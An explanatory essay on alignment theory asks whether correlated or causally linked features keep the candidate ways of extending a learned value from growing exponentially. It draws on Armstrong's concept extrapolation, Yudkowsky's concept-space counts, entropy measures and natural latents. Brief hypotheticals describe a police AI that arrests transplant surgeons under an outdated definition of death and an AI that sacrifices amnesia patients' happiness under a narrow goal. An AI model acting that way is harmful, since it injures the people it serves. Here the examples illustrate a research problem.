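# Whether correlated features keep candidate value extrapolations from growing exponentially

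## Why might n features give 2^n ways to extend a value?

Value extrapolation means extending a value, goal or reward that people have defined on familiar cases to unfamiliar ones. It is one form of concept extrapolation, which does the same for concepts of any kind. Stuart Armstrong, a former researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute who later joined the company Aligned AI, has worked on both as problems in artificial intelligence (AI) safety. A system that learns what people want from examples will eventually act in situations the examples do not cover. Franklin, Gorman and colleagues (2023) argue in *Concept Extrapolation*, a short primer co-written by Armstrong, that an AI system needs the ability to extrapolate in order to act in accordance with human values.

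Examples rarely settle how to extend a value, because several of their properties usually fit the labels equally well and each supports a different extension. If a situation has n properties, each either present or absent, there are 2^n possible combinations of them and, on one natural way of counting, about as many ways to extend the value. Ten properties give roughly a thousand ways, and forty give roughly a trillion. But real properties do not vary freely. For example, people who smile also tend to say that they are happy, and there are causes behind that. Whether such correlations and causes keep the number small depends on which of three very different numbers the argument counts, and these are easy to confuse.

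### Happiness as a bundle of features

Armstrong's own example, in *Reward splintering for AI design*, is happiness. Genuine smiles are good evidence of it, and so is the answer "I am happy" in a survey. Other features include brain chemicals such as serotonin and dopamine, and conditions so familiar that nobody states them, such as that the happy being is biological and stays the same individual over time. Armstrong thinks "happiness", like most descriptive labels, refers to this whole bundle of correlated features rather than to a fundamental concept. He compares it with the g factor, a measure of intelligence defined by the correlation between different mental abilities. Franklin and colleagues go further and hold that every human concept outside mathematics is such a bundle.

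A feature is a property of a situation that can be present or absent. In a simplified version of the example, the three features are that a person smiles, says "I am happy", and clicks "satisfied" on a form after dealing with an AI system. A combination specifies whether each feature is present or absent. Three features have eight combinations, from all present to all absent.

Now suppose people collect examples of such encounters and label each one good or bad, and the system has to learn from the labels what to bring about. In every good example the person smiles, says the words and clicks, and in every bad example the person does none of these. Because the features always agree in the labelled data (complete correlation), nobody can tell from the labels which of them matters. The system may also have unlabelled data, which are encounters it observes without being told their value. A candidate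 is a way of extending the value that agrees with all the labelled examples. "Good means that the person smiles" is one candidate, and "good means that the person clicks" is another.

Later, the features stop occurring together. A person with frozen facial muscles is happy but cannot smile. Someone else smiles but leaves before filling in the form, and another person is bored and clicks at random. The most extreme case on Armstrong's list is a simple program that prints "I am happy" forever. He uses the term model splintering for cases like these, where features no longer occur together and a concept built on them no longer clearly applies. When the concept is a reward or a value, the terms are reward splintering and value splintering. In a medical example from the primer by Franklin and colleagues, a stopped heart was once a good definition of death because permanent unresponsiveness and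 the decay of the brain always went with it. Then surgeons learned to stop and restart a heart, so a police AI with the old definition would arrest transplant surgeons.

Model splintering is related to distribution shift, the machine-learning term for a change in which combinations of features occur, or how often, between learning and use. A distribution can shift without model splintering, for example if the share of happy people rises from half to nine tenths while smiles, words and clicks still always agree. The counting argument concerns shifts that produce combinations missing from the labelled data.

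A second description of the value also makes little difference until it gives different answers from the first. In Armstrong's essay, a system starts with the click as its only measure of reward. It then gains the ability to detect smiles, re-examines its old data and finds that smiles match clicks almost perfectly. The reward could now be the click, the smile or some mixture, but the choice makes little difference, because on the data so far a policy that maximises one also maximises the other. The reward splinters only when the system meets situations in which smiles and clicks no longer match.

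A wrong choice at that moment is a minor inconvenience for a purely descriptive concept, but it can do much more harm for a value. Armstrong illustrates the difference with anterograde amnesia, a condition in which people cannot form new memories. A psychologist who decides that such patients do not have "true happiness" is only distinguishing two kinds of happiness. An AI system with the same definition as its goal would have no reason to protect the patients' happiness and could sacrifice it to other ends.

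### Three counts

Suppose there are n features, and every labelled example either has all of them and is labelled good, or has none of them and is labelled bad. The number of candidate ways to extend the value depends on which rules we consider.

If the value depends on exactly one feature, there are n candidates, one for each feature, so the count grows linearly with the number of features. With three features, the good thing could be the smile, the words or the click. Reversed rules, such as "good means that the person does not smile", are excluded because they contradict both labels.

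Suppose instead that the value requires every feature in some subset and ignores the rest. For example, one candidate requires a smile and a click, whatever the person says. Each feature is either in the required subset or out of it, which gives 2^n subsets. Excluding the empty subset, which would make every situation good, even one with none of the features, leaves 2^n − 1 candidates. For three features, the seven candidates are the three single features, the three pairs and the full set. The claim that n features give about 2^n extensions fits this way of counting most naturally.

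The most permissive option is to allow any rule that assigns good or bad to each of the 2^n combinations of features. The labelled examples fix the assignments for two combinations, all features present and all absent, and leave the other 2^n − 2 free. Each free combination doubles the number of possible rules, so there are 2^(2^n − 2) candidates. With three features, six combinations are free and there are 64 candidates. Most of the 64 are strange. Under one of them, which fits the labelled examples as well as any other, a person's state is good if exactly one feature is present or all three are, and bad otherwise.

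| Rules allowed as candidates | Number | n = 2 | n = 3 | n = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One feature decides | n | 2 | 3 | 10 |
| A required subset decides | 2^n − 1 | 3 | 7 | 1,023 |
| Any rule over combinations | 2^(2^n − 2) | 4 | 64 | 2^1022 |

The last entry is a number with 308 digits. With two features, the counts are 2, 3 and 4, which may be one reason they are easy to confuse. Small examples tend to have two features, such as a smile and a caption or an animal and its background, so the choice between the counts hardly matters in them.

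The number of candidates can still be enormous if we allow only sensible-looking rules, for example by requiring that adding a feature never turn a good situation into a bad one. Under this restriction, if a smile alone is good, a smile with a click is good too. For three features, this cuts the 64 candidates to 18, among them "a smile, or both the words and the click" and "at least two of the three". For ten features, if every combination with six or more present is good and every combination with four or fewer is bad, the 252 combinations with exactly five can be labeled in any way without breaking the restriction. That leaves at least 2^252 candidates, a number with 76 digits.

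The required-subset count describes a realistic case, because people do care about combinations of unrelated properties. A commenter under an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, discussed below, imagines a vanadium collector who can carry only small rocks. Rock size and vanadium content are unrelated, but the collector has good reason to want a word for small rocks that contain vanadium. A value can likewise pick out a combination of features that serves someone's purposes, even if those features are not correlated.

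The table depends on two further assumptions. The first is that only two combinations are labelled, which is the least informative data that still include a good and a bad case. Real data usually cover more. If the labels cover k different combinations, the any-rule count falls to 2^(2^n − k), so each newly labelled combination halves it. Gaps remain wherever features never occurred together in the data. *Reward splintering for AI design* describes an AI that is both police officer and social worker. Its examples reward it for making people happy and for enforcing the law, but the two never arise together, so no label covers a case where enforcing the law makes someone unhappy.

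The other assumption is that somebody has already decided what the features are. In *18 - Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (Filan, 2022), an interview for the podcast AXRP, Armstrong gives an example that shows why this matters. Each picture has one handwritten digit above another, and two zeros are labeled "zero" while two ones are labeled "one". A person sees two features, the upper digit and the lower digit. But the pictures have hundreds of features if each piece of a digit counts as one, since any piece, such as the upper left curve of a zero, is enough to tell a zero from a one. Two features give three required-subset candidates, while two hundred give about 10^60 for the same pictures and labels.

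Armstrong answers that unlabelled data show which division into features is useful. If the system sees many pictures with a zero above a one, it should treat the upper and lower digits as features that vary separately. If it sees pictures in which only the left half of a digit has changed, it should divide them differently. On this account, n depends on which features vary separately in the situations the system later encounters, so the examples alone do not determine it.

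New features also keep appearing. Each one adds one to the single-feature count and roughly doubles the required-subset count. It squares the any-rule count and then multiplies the result by four, so 64 candidates for three features become 16,384 for four. Filan gave the example of the length of the Bitcoin blockchain, a feature that hardly anyone cares about and that grows almost every day. For any value, there is a candidate that agrees with it until the chain reaches some length and reverses it afterwards. Armstrong accepted that the space of possible extrapolations is "always huge and growing", though he does not see the explosion as much of a problem. Learning more can also merge candidates. In the police example, the system might develop the feature "people approve of this", find that both reported happiness and law enforcement are instances of it, and so form one reward that also covers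 cases where the two conflict.

### Yudkowsky's count of possible concepts

The any-rule count is much older than the work on value extrapolation. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) described it for concepts in general in *Superexponential Conceptspace, and Simple Words*, using an example adapted from Tom Mitchell's textbook *Machine Learning*. The task is to learn the concept "good days on which to play tennis". A day's sky is sunny, cloudy or rainy, its air is warm or cold, its humidity is normal or high, and its wind is strong or weak, so there are 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 24 possible days.

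The learner in the example considers only rules that, for each attribute, either require a particular value or allow any value. This gives 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 108 rules, plus one that rejects every day, for a total of 109. An unrestricted learner would have to consider all 2^24 = 16,777,216 possible sets of days. These include reasonable concepts that the restricted rules cannot express, such as "sunny or warm", and concepts that amount to a bare list of days.

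Yudkowsky then gives the learner three labelled days. Two are good, and both are sunny, warm and humid, one with strong wind and one with weak wind. The third is bad, and it is rainy, cold, humid and windy. Of the 109 restricted rules, 6 still fit. All of them require sun, warmth or both, and some also require high humidity. In the unrestricted space, each label removes half of the remaining concepts, so three labels leave 2^21, or about two million. Any two of these concepts disagree about at least one of the 21 days the learner has not seen.

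The gap widens with the number of attributes. With forty attributes of two values each, there are 2^40 possible examples, over a trillion, and 2^(2^40) possible concepts. Under the restricted form, about 64 well-chosen examples would still be enough to find the right rule, if the right rule has that form, because each example can eliminate half of the remaining rules. Without the restriction, the learner would have to see every possible example, leaving none to predict. Yudkowsky concludes that learning "is nearly all inductive bias", where inductive bias is the learner's prior restriction to, or preference for, some rules over others.

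His restricted form and the required-subset count are closely related. With n features that are present or absent, the form allows three options for each (require presence, require absence, or accept either). Including the rule that rejects everything, that gives 3^n + 1 rules. The label on the all-present example eliminates that rule and every rule that requires an absence. The label on the all-absent example eliminates the rule that accepts everything. Only the 2^n − 1 required subsets remain. The two labels reduce the count from 28 to 7 for three features and from 59,050 to 1,023 for ten.

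His point about halving also applies here, and it affects how alarming each count is. With ten features, four well-chosen further labels are enough to identify the right candidate if a single feature decides. If a required subset decides, ten labels are enough. People can be shown ten situations, each missing a different one of the features, and any situation they call bad is missing a required feature. If any rule may be right, they have to label all 1,022 remaining combinations. So the required-subset count grows exponentially, but the number of labels needed grows only linearly with the number of features. Under the any-rule count, the number of labels grows exponentially too. This assumes that people can produce the situations to be labelled, such as a person who smiles and says "I am happy" and then does not click.

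### Where the 2^n claim comes from

Yudkowsky's essay is about concepts and the proper use of words. It does not give a number for the ways to extend a value, and neither do the later texts that come closest to the claim.

*(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why*, an overview of research groups by Thomas Larsen and Eli Lifland (2022), describes Armstrong's plan as first maintaining a set of all the extrapolations consistent with the training data, then picking a safe one. It says a good algorithm would generate classifiers that extrapolate "in all the different ways". A footnote adds that the classifiers only need to span the set of extrapolations, so that the correct one is a linear combination of those the algorithm found. Although this overview seems the most likely source of the 2^n claim, neither the sentence nor the footnote gives a number, so the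 claim shouldn't be attributed to Larsen and Lifland.

The footnote does lead to such a number, however, after a little algebra that the paper leaves out. Suppose each rule is a function that equals 1 for good and 0 for bad. The rule "smiles or says the words" then equals smile + words − smile × words, where the product is the rule that requires both. Every candidate in the any-rule count can likewise be written as a weighted sum of required-subset rules. There are 2^n − 1 of these rules, and reaching every candidate takes at least that many, because a candidate's labels can vary in 2^n − 1 independent directions. Seven classifiers therefore span all 64 candidates for three features, and 1,023 span the 2^1022 candidates for ten. If the true value is a weighted sum of single features, n classifiers are enough. The same reasoning covers values that come in degrees, where the number of candidates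 is infinite and only the number of directions remains useful.

The number of possible descriptions is easy to confuse with the number of possible concepts, as two versions of a LessWrong wiki entry illustrate. The current version of *Superexponential Conceptspace* starts with n yes-or-no properties, which give 2^n descriptions of possible objects and 2^(2^n) concepts, since a concept can include or exclude each description. An earlier version started with n objects in the world and arrived at 2^n possible concepts. Both statements are correct, but a reader who remembers only "2^n concepts" and takes n to be the number of features will use 2^n where the correct count is 2^(2^n).

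In March 2022, a commenter on *We're Aligned AI, AMA*, a question session that Armstrong and his colleagues held on the Effective Altruism Forum, worried that a system which keeps extending its values could change in ways that are very bad for humans. The commenter gave the superexponential size of concept space as one of two reasons. This objection to value extrapolation uses the any-rule count, again without a figure for values. The 2^n claim is best understood as combining Armstrong's picture of values as labels on bundles of features with the kind of counting that Yudkowsky did for concepts.

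### What independence contributes

All three counts are of rules, and none of them depends on probability. Probability matters when we ask whether two different rules will ever disagree about a real case.

The candidates "good means a smile" and "good means a smile and a click" disagree only about people who smile and do not click. If no such person ever turns up, the two candidates always give the same result, and counting them as two ways to extend the value reflects only a difference in their definitions.

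Features are independent if knowing some of them gives no information about the others. The probability of any combination is then the product of the probabilities of its parts. As long as each feature is sometimes present and sometimes absent, that product is never zero, so all 2^n combinations can occur. For example, if three independent features are each present half the time, one person in four smiles without clicking. Any two different candidates disagree about at least one combination, so given enough time, every pair of candidates will disagree about a case that actually occurs.

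The argument requires only that every combination of features has some chance of occurring, however small, which is a weaker condition than independence. If only one smiling person in a thousand fails to click, smiles and clicks are far from independent, but the two candidates still differ about that person.

The argument also assumes that the features are perfectly correlated in the labelled data but independent afterwards, and these assumptions are in tension. If the features had always been independent, such a correlation would have been very unlikely. With three independent features, each present half the time, a random example has a one in four chance of having all of them or none, and the chance of ten such examples in a row is less than one in a million. So either someone selected the examples, or the features really were correlated when people labelled them and something later broke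 the link. Either way, the argument assumes a particular kind of distribution shift, and its strength depends on how large that shift is.

Yudkowsky imagined a space with one dimension for every attribute a thing can have. He remarked in passing that this space may be too poorly defined to have a size, because it includes correlated attributes such as density, volume and mass. Density and volume together determine mass, so only two of the three can vary freely. He did not adjust his count of concepts for this. The features of happiness lie somewhere between that case and full independence, since a smile does not determine a click but the two usually occur together. What happens to each of the three counts, n, 2^n − 1 and 2^(2^n − 2), when the features are not independent?

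## How far does correlation reduce the count?

If smiles and clicks agree in nine encounters out of ten, all four combinations of the two still occur, but two of them are rare. With a hundred correlated features, most combinations would never turn up in a lifetime. The list of possible combinations is still as long as it would be for independent features, so to measure how much correlation helps, we need a count that gives less weight to rare combinations.

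### Counting with entropy

Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. If a feature is present with probability p, its entropy is

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

A feature that is present half the time has an entropy of one bit. A feature that is present in 1% of cases has only 0.08 bits, because anyone who guesses "absent" will nearly always be right. Joint entropy applies the same idea to whole combinations. If p(x) is the probability of combination x, then

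H(X₁, …, Xₙ) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x),

where the sum runs over all 2^n combinations. This is the number of bits needed on average to state the values of all the features together. It reaches its maximum of n bits when the features are independent and each is present half the time.

The effective count is two to the power of the joint entropy. Ecologists count species in a similar way, and Jost (2006) explains why the conversion matters in *Entropy and diversity*. A community of sixteen equally common species is twice as diverse as a community of eight, but their entropies are 4 bits and 3 bits. Raising two to those powers gives 16 and 8. When some species are rarer than others, the effective number is the number of equally common species that would have the same entropy.

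Suppose smiles and clicks each occur half the time and agree 90% of the time. The four combinations then have probabilities of 45%, 45%, 5% and 5%, which gives a joint entropy of 1.47 bits and an effective count of 2.8 instead of 4.

The gap between the separate entropies and the joint entropy is the total correlation:

TC = H(X₁) + … + H(Xₙ) − H(X₁, …, Xₙ).

In the example, the total correlation is 2 − 1.47 = 0.53 bits, and each full bit would halve the effective count. Total correlation is never negative, and Ver Steeg and Galstyan (2014) note in *Discovering Structure in High-Dimensional Data Through Correlation Explanation* that it is zero only if the features are independent.

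The count can also be small without any correlation if the features are lopsided, meaning that nearly all cases have them or nearly all lack them. Thirty independent features, each present in 1% of cases, have an effective count of about five. Some features in Armstrong's bundle for happiness are also lopsided. Nearly every happy being anyone has met is biological, so "is biological" adds almost nothing to the count today.

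### Perfectly correlated blocks

The populations in the cases that follow are invented, and their figures come from the definitions above, not from published measurements.

Suppose 30 features fall into six independent blocks of five. The five features in a block are always present or absent together, and each block is present half the time. The features' individual entropies add up to 30 bits, but six bits, one per block, are enough to describe a situation. The total correlation is the difference, 24 bits, and the count falls from 2^30, about a billion, to 2^6 = 64.

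With 30 features in blocks of five, correlation reduces the count by a factor of almost 17 million, but the count still grows exponentially. Sixty features form twelve blocks and give 4,096 combinations, and 100 features give over a million. The count is 2^(n/5) for n features, so each additional feature multiplies it by 1.15 on average, while an independent feature would double it.

The count keeps growing if new features form new blocks, but if they all join the existing six, it stays at 64 however many features are added. More generally, if k hidden bits fully determine every feature, at most 2^k combinations can occur, whatever n is. Each feature can copy a hidden bit or depend on the bits through any other fixed rule, such as "present if exactly one of the first two bits is on".

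Armstrong's pictures of one digit above another would fit this description if the digits were printed in a single typeface. Each digit is a zero or a one, so two choices would determine all of a picture's hundreds of features, and only four combinations would occur. But the digits are handwritten, and the curve of a zero differs from one writer to the next, so more than four combinations occur.

### One cause, copied with errors

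Features of people rarely agree perfectly either. Suppose each feature copies one hidden fair bit, such as whether a person is happy, with an independent 5% chance of error. Two features agree if both are right or both are wrong, which happens in 90.5% of cases. Their correlation is 0.81, which most researchers who study people would consider very strong.

Knowing the hidden bit does not tell you which features have copied it wrongly. Each feature has a 5% chance of error, which adds 0.286 bits of entropy. Ten or more features together almost determine the hidden bit, so the joint entropy of n features is then very close to 1 + 0.286n bits. For 30 features that is 9.6 bits, or roughly 770 combinations. For 100 features it is 29.6 bits, or about 840 million combinations.

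| Features | n = 30 | n = 60 | n = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1.1 billion | 1.2 × 10^18 | 1.3 × 10^30 |
| Perfect blocks of five | 64 | 4,096 | 1,048,576 |
| Error-free copies of six hidden bits | 64 | 64 | 64 |
| Copies of one hidden bit, 5% errors | 770 | 300,000 | 840 million |

If 100 features copy a single hidden bit with 5% errors, they leave about 800 times as many combinations as twenty independent blocks without errors. Adding hidden bits makes surprisingly little difference. With six hidden bits and the same error rate, the count is 32 times larger, about 27 billion, but the error rate still determines how fast it grows as features are added.

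Lower error rates slow the growth but don't stop it. If each feature errs 1% of the time, 100 features have an effective count of about 540, few enough for a person to look through. With 1,000 features, the effective count is about 4 × 10^24.

A common cause can explain all the correlation among features and still leave many combinations. Ver Steeg and Galstyan measure how well a hidden factor explains a set of variables by how much their total correlation falls once the factor is known. For a true common cause, it falls to zero. In the example with 100 features, the hidden bit accounts for all 70 bits of total correlation. The other 28.6 bits are specific to individual features, so no common cause can explain them.

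Ver Steeg and Galstyan applied their method to a personality survey in which about ten thousand people rated their agreement with fifty statements about themselves on a five-point scale. Without being told how many groups to look for, the method sorted the statements into five, which matched the five personality traits the survey was designed to measure. If each person gave the same answer to every statement in a group, there could be at most 5^5 = 3,125 different answer sheets. But the method groups statements whose answers depend on each other, even if they are not identical, so finding five groups is not evidence that only a few thousand answer sheets occur.

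In *An analytically tractable model of neural population activity*, Macke, Opper and Bethge (2010) studied a model similar to the common-cause example, in which each neuron in a population either fires or stays silent. The neurons receive correlated inputs that follow a bell curve, and each fires if its input is positive. They found that once the population is large, the joint entropy grows in proportion to the number of neurons and "does not saturate".

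They also found that the entropy per neuron falls at first and then settles. The 5% example has a similar pattern. The first feature adds 1 bit, the second 0.45, the third 0.36 and the fourth 0.31, and later additions level off at 0.286. From the first four alone, a reader could easily think that the additions would fall to zero.

A different kind of common cause with the same correlation of 0.81 can slow the growth without stopping it. Suppose each feature is present half the time and the features are interchangeable, meaning that all combinations with the same number of features present are equally likely. Macke and colleagues derive the highest entropy that a large population of such features can have for a given correlation. For 0.81 the maximum is 0.286 bits per feature, the same as in the 5% example. Their bell-curve model with the same correlation gives about 0.22 bits per feature,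 so the count still grows exponentially, but more slowly.

Entropy per feature also has a minimum. If a fraction r of the features is present, each feature has at least 4r(1 − r) bits of entropy, and this bound averages 1 − ρ when the correlation is ρ. A large population with a correlation of 0.81 therefore has at least 0.19 bits per feature. For interchangeable features like these, the number of candidates still grows exponentially at any correlation below 1.

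### When does the growth stop?

The general condition comes from adding features one at a time. Crutchfield and Feldman (2001), in *Regularities Unseen, Randomness Observed*, study sequences of symbols, where each new symbol adds its conditional entropy, meaning the uncertainty that remains about it for someone who has seen all the earlier ones. The same rule holds for a list of features:

H(X₁, …, Xₙ) = H(X₁) + H(X₂ | X₁) + … + H(Xₙ | X₁, …, Xₙ₋₁).

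The vertical bar means "given". If the terms stay above some fixed amount, however small, the joint entropy grows at least in proportion to n and the effective count grows exponentially. Exponential growth stops only if the independent variation that each new feature adds shrinks towards zero. (Strictly, the average addition has to shrink, so an occasional large one does no harm if such features become rare enough.)

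Even then the count may keep growing, only more slowly. Crutchfield and Feldman discuss the Thue–Morse sequence, which starts from a 1 and repeatedly replaces every 1 with 10 and every 0 with 01. This gives 10, then 1001, then 10010110. Someone who starts reading at an unknown place in the sequence gets better at predicting the next symbol, and the uncertainty per symbol tends to zero. But the total uncertainty still grows with the logarithm of the length, so the count doubles when the length roughly doubles, rather than with every symbol. Their formula gives an effective count of 96 for a stretch of 33 symbols, compared with 8.6 billion if the symbols were independent, and 192 for a stretch of 65.

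The count stays below a fixed limit only if the additions shrink fast enough for their sum to be finite. Suppose that in the common-cause example the errors of the first feature add 1 bit, those of the second a quarter of a bit, those of the third a ninth, and so on. All the errors together then add at most 1.64 bits, and the effective count never exceeds about six. But the hundredth feature could err only about once in 190,000 cases. It is hard to think of a hundred signs of happiness, or of anything else about people, whose reliability improves that quickly.

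Redundant descriptions meet the condition. A list that includes a person's height in metres, then in feet, then whether the person is taller than a certain doorway, soon adds nothing new. But a list that keeps adding features from unrelated parts of the world does not meet the condition. Filan's example is the length of the Bitcoin blockchain, which gives no information about smiles. A yes-or-no feature based on that length, such as whether its last digit is even, adds a full bit and doubles the effective count, however strongly the features already on the list are correlated.

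### Why a count of dimensions misleads

A researcher who wants to know how many independent features lie behind a large correlated set will often calculate the participation ratio. *Statistics of correlations in nonlinear recurrent neural networks* (2025) describes it as one of the most usual ways to quantify dimensionality. It starts from the covariance matrix, which records how each pair of variables varies together. The eigenvalues λ₁, …, λₙ of this matrix are the amounts of variance along n perpendicular directions, and the participation ratio is

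PR = (λ₁ + … + λₙ)² / (λ₁² + … + λₙ²).

If D directions have equal variance and the rest have none, the ratio is D. So for perfect blocks of equal size, it correctly gives six for 30 features in six blocks and twelve for 60 features in twelve blocks.

With noisy copies it goes badly wrong. Mazzucato, Fontanini and La Camera (2015), in *Stimuli reduce the dimensionality of cortical activity*, worked out the ratio for neurons whose activity has equal variance and the same correlation r between every pair:

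PR = n / (1 + (n − 1)r²).

As n grows, this ratio levels off at 1/r². For a correlation of 0.81, it is 1.50 at 30 features and 1.52 at 100, and it can never exceed 1.53. The effective count of combinations is 770 at 30 features and 840 million at 100, but someone who took the ratio as the number of independent features would expect about three in both cases.

The reason is that the ratio squares the variances. With 100 features, one direction, which amounts to the number of features present, carries 81% of the variance. The other 99 each carry about 0.2%, and squaring makes such small shares negligible. But those 99 directions contain the independent errors, which produce nearly all the different combinations. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (2025) calls the ratio a "softer" lower bound on the rank, which is the number of directions with any variance.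 Here the rank is 100.

Mazzucato and colleagues also considered neurons in Q clusters, correlated only within each cluster. The limit on dimensionality is then Q/r², where r is the correlation within a cluster, so six clusters with a correlation of 0.81 would appear to have at most about nine dimensions, however many noisy features they contained.

The participation ratio can also be far too high. Suppose five independent fair bits define 31 features, one for each non-empty set of bits, and a feature is present when an odd number of the bits in its set are on. Any two of these features are uncorrelated, so the participation ratio is 31, as it would be for independent features. But the five bits determine every feature, so only 32 combinations occur, instead of the roughly two billion that independent features would allow. Even a complete table of pairwise correlations would not reveal this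 restriction.

### From combinations back to candidates

The effective count is a number of combinations, but the number of candidates is what matters for value extrapolation. To get the number of candidates from the effective count, we can treat two rules as the same candidate if they differ only on combinations that never occur.

Suppose m combinations occur and people have labelled t of them. An unrestricted rule can classify each of the other m − t combinations as good or bad, so there are 2^(m − t) candidates. This is the earlier any-rule count with m in place of 2^n.

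In the example with six blocks, m is 64. If the labelled examples cover only "everything present" and "everything absent", t is 2 and there are 2^62 candidates, or about 4.6 × 10^18. That is far fewer than without correlation, when the exponent was over a billion, but still far too many to list.

Correlation reduces the number of restricted rules much more. If a value requires one feature of a block, also requiring the other four makes no difference, because the five always occur together. Rules therefore differ only in which blocks they require. For 30 features in six blocks of five, 63 rules remain out of about a billion.

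| Rules allowed as candidates | 30 independent features | 30 features in 6 blocks | 60 features in 12 blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| One feature decides | 30 | 6 | 12 |
| A required subset decides | 1,073,741,823 | 63 | 4,095 |
| Any rule over combinations | 2^1,073,741,822 | 2^62 | 2^4,094 |

In all three rows, the number of blocks replaces the number of features. If a required subset determines the value, people can find the right subset with six well-chosen labels instead of thirty. If any rule may be right, they would have to label all 62 remaining combinations. Perfect correlation therefore makes a hard problem easy only if the value has a simple form.

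Noisy copies do not reduce m in this way, because every combination has some chance of occurring, so m is strictly 2^n. In practice, a system that encounters a million situations encounters at most a million different combinations, which limits m however many features there are, but nobody knows in advance which combinations those will be.

Candidates can also disagree often even when the features usually agree. In the common-cause example with 30 features and 5% errors, any two features agree in more than 90% of cases. The rules "good means a smile" and "good means a smile and a click" disagree in about 5% of cases, but the smile rule and a rule that requires all 30 features disagree in 39%. This is because a happy person shows all 30 features only about a fifth of the time, as each feature is another chance for an error.

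### Rare combinations remain possible

The effective count can leave out combinations that do occur. Jost describes a family of effective numbers that differ in how they treat rare species. Order 0 counts every species equally, however rare. Order 1, which is based on entropy, weights each species by its frequency. Order 2 favours common species and equals one divided by the chance that two random draws give the same species.

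For the 30 noisy features, these numbers are about a billion, 770 and 40. For 100, they are 1.3 × 10^30, 840 million and 43,000. All three grow exponentially, but the smaller ones make the count look more reassuring at any given number of features.

The usual description of the effective count, as roughly the number of combinations that occur with appreciable frequency, also needs care, because that number depends on the share of cases we want to cover. With 100 noisy features, about 159 million combinations have at most five features that differ from the hidden bit, and these cover 62% of cases. Covering 99% of cases requires allowing up to ten differences, which gives about 39 trillion combinations. The effective count, 840 million, lies between these figures. It tracks the rate of growth well but is a poor guide to how many combinations someone would have to check to be safe.

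All these figures also depend on how situations are drawn. If the error rate of the 30 features rises from 5% to 20%, perhaps because the system now serves people who show their moods differently, the effective count rises from 770 to about 6.6 million, even though the features and labelled examples are the same. An AI system that deliberately searches for unusual combinations changes the draw even more, since it can pick one that ordinary encounters would almost never produce.

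## Does causal structure hold the count down?

A correlation shows how often two features have agreed so far, but whether they keep agreeing depends on what makes them agree. If happiness causes smiling, the two stay together for as long as that causal mechanism works, even in situations the earlier data didn't cover. Causal structure might therefore keep the number of combinations small where correlation alone could not.

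### Why features go together

*Towards Causal Representation Learning* (Schölkopf, Locatello et al., 2021) starts from a principle of the philosopher Hans Reichenbach. If two features are statistically dependent, some variable influences both and accounts for all of the dependence. That variable may be one of the two features, in which case it causes the other. The paper's example is that European countries with more storks have higher birth rates. Storks might bring babies, babies might attract storks, or economic development might affect both, and data on storks and births alone are not enough to distinguish these cases.

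A good mood is a common cause of smiling and of saying "I am happy". It can also start a causal chain, if people in a good mood stay until the end of a conversation and only those who stay see the form with the "satisfied" button. If a link in the middle of a chain breaks, the features after it no longer correlate with the features before it. A break between a common cause and one of its effects only stops that effect from correlating with the rest.

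Selection can correlate features that have no causal connection, a case Reichenbach's principle leaves out. Suppose smiles and clicks are independent, but the people who collect the examples keep only clear-cut cases, where a person does both or neither. Smiles and clicks are then completely correlated in the labelled data. This correlation gives no protection later, because the discarded combinations still occur outside the data set.

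Schölkopf and colleagues write each feature as

Xᵢ := fᵢ(PAᵢ, Uᵢ),

where PAᵢ stands for the feature's direct causes (its parents), fᵢ is the mechanism, and Uᵢ is noise, meaning everything else that affects the feature. The noise terms are independent of each other. In the earlier sum for the joint entropy, each feature then depends only on its parents:

H(X₁, …, Xₙ) = H(X₁ | PA₁) + … + H(Xₙ | PAₙ).

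A term is zero only if the parents fully determine the feature. In the earlier common-cause example, the 5% errors kept the common cause from fully determining each feature, so a causal graph with noisy mechanisms still gives exponential growth. Causal structure limits the count only if the mechanisms are reliable and stay reliable when circumstances change.

### Property clusters and natural latents

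Yudkowsky's essay *The Cluster Structure of Thingspace* treats a category such as "bird" as a cluster of similar things. Robins and sparrows lie near the centre and penguins further out, and there may be no set of properties that all birds have and all other things lack. The philosopher Richard Boyd argued that many natural kinds are clusters of properties that causal mechanisms hold together. Members of a species resemble each other because they interbreed, inherit similar genes and develop in similar ways, even though no single property is essential. His 1988 essay *How to Be a Moral Realist* extends this account to moral goodness, which he took to be a cluster of human goods, such as friendship and health, together with the mechanisms that make them support each other.

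If Boyd is right, someone who wants to extend a value to a new case should ask whether the mechanisms still operate there. The main difficulty is deciding which mechanisms belong to the kind. Brain chemistry makes happy people smile and say they are happy, but good manners produce the same smile and words. Whether a polite smile belongs in the cluster depends on whether manners count as one of its mechanisms. The causal facts leave that open, so people decide it according to what they want the category for.

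Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask a more precise question about shared concepts. A latent is a variable that is not directly observed but that a model uses to explain observations. Suppose two observers, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about two parts of the world but may explain them with different latents. Wentworth and Lorell ask when Alice can be certain that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever latent he uses.

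They answer that her latent must meet two conditions, mediation and redundancy. Mediation means that the two parts are independent given the latent, so the latent accounts for everything they have in common. Redundancy means that either part alone is enough to work out the latent. A latent that meets both conditions is a natural latent. Temperature is an example for a gas at equilibrium. Anyone can measure it from any reasonably large portion of the gas, and given the temperature, the molecules in one portion give almost no information about those in a distant one.

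The proof is short. Bob's latent also has to account for everything the two parts have in common. Alice's latent is information that both parts contain, so Bob's latent must determine it. Conversely, Bob could use either part as his latent. If Alice's latent is a function of his in both cases, then each part alone determines it, which is the redundancy condition. The result still holds when there are small errors in the two conditions.

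The earlier population of 30 features that copy a hidden bit with 5% errors shows how little this restricts the number of combinations. A single feature leaves 0.286 bits of uncertainty about the hidden bit, so one feature alone badly fails the redundancy condition. Wentworth and Lorell recommend grouping many observations into a few large parts. With two groups of 15 features, either group leaves only about a millionth of a bit of uncertainty, so the hidden bit is very nearly a natural latent. The effective count is still 770, because the theorem concerns what the parts share, and nearly all the combinations come from errors they do not share.

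The theorem also doesn't show that a natural latent exists. In the exact case, one exists only if some quantity computed from the first part always equals a quantity computed from the second, and the parts are otherwise independent. Wentworth and Lorell expect many kinds of mind to use natural latents where they exist, but they offer this as an intuition, not as part of the proof. In an online post also titled *Natural Latents*, they announced a proof that whenever a looser, probabilistic kind of natural latent exists, a strict one does too, but they later withdrew the proof because of a fatal flaw.

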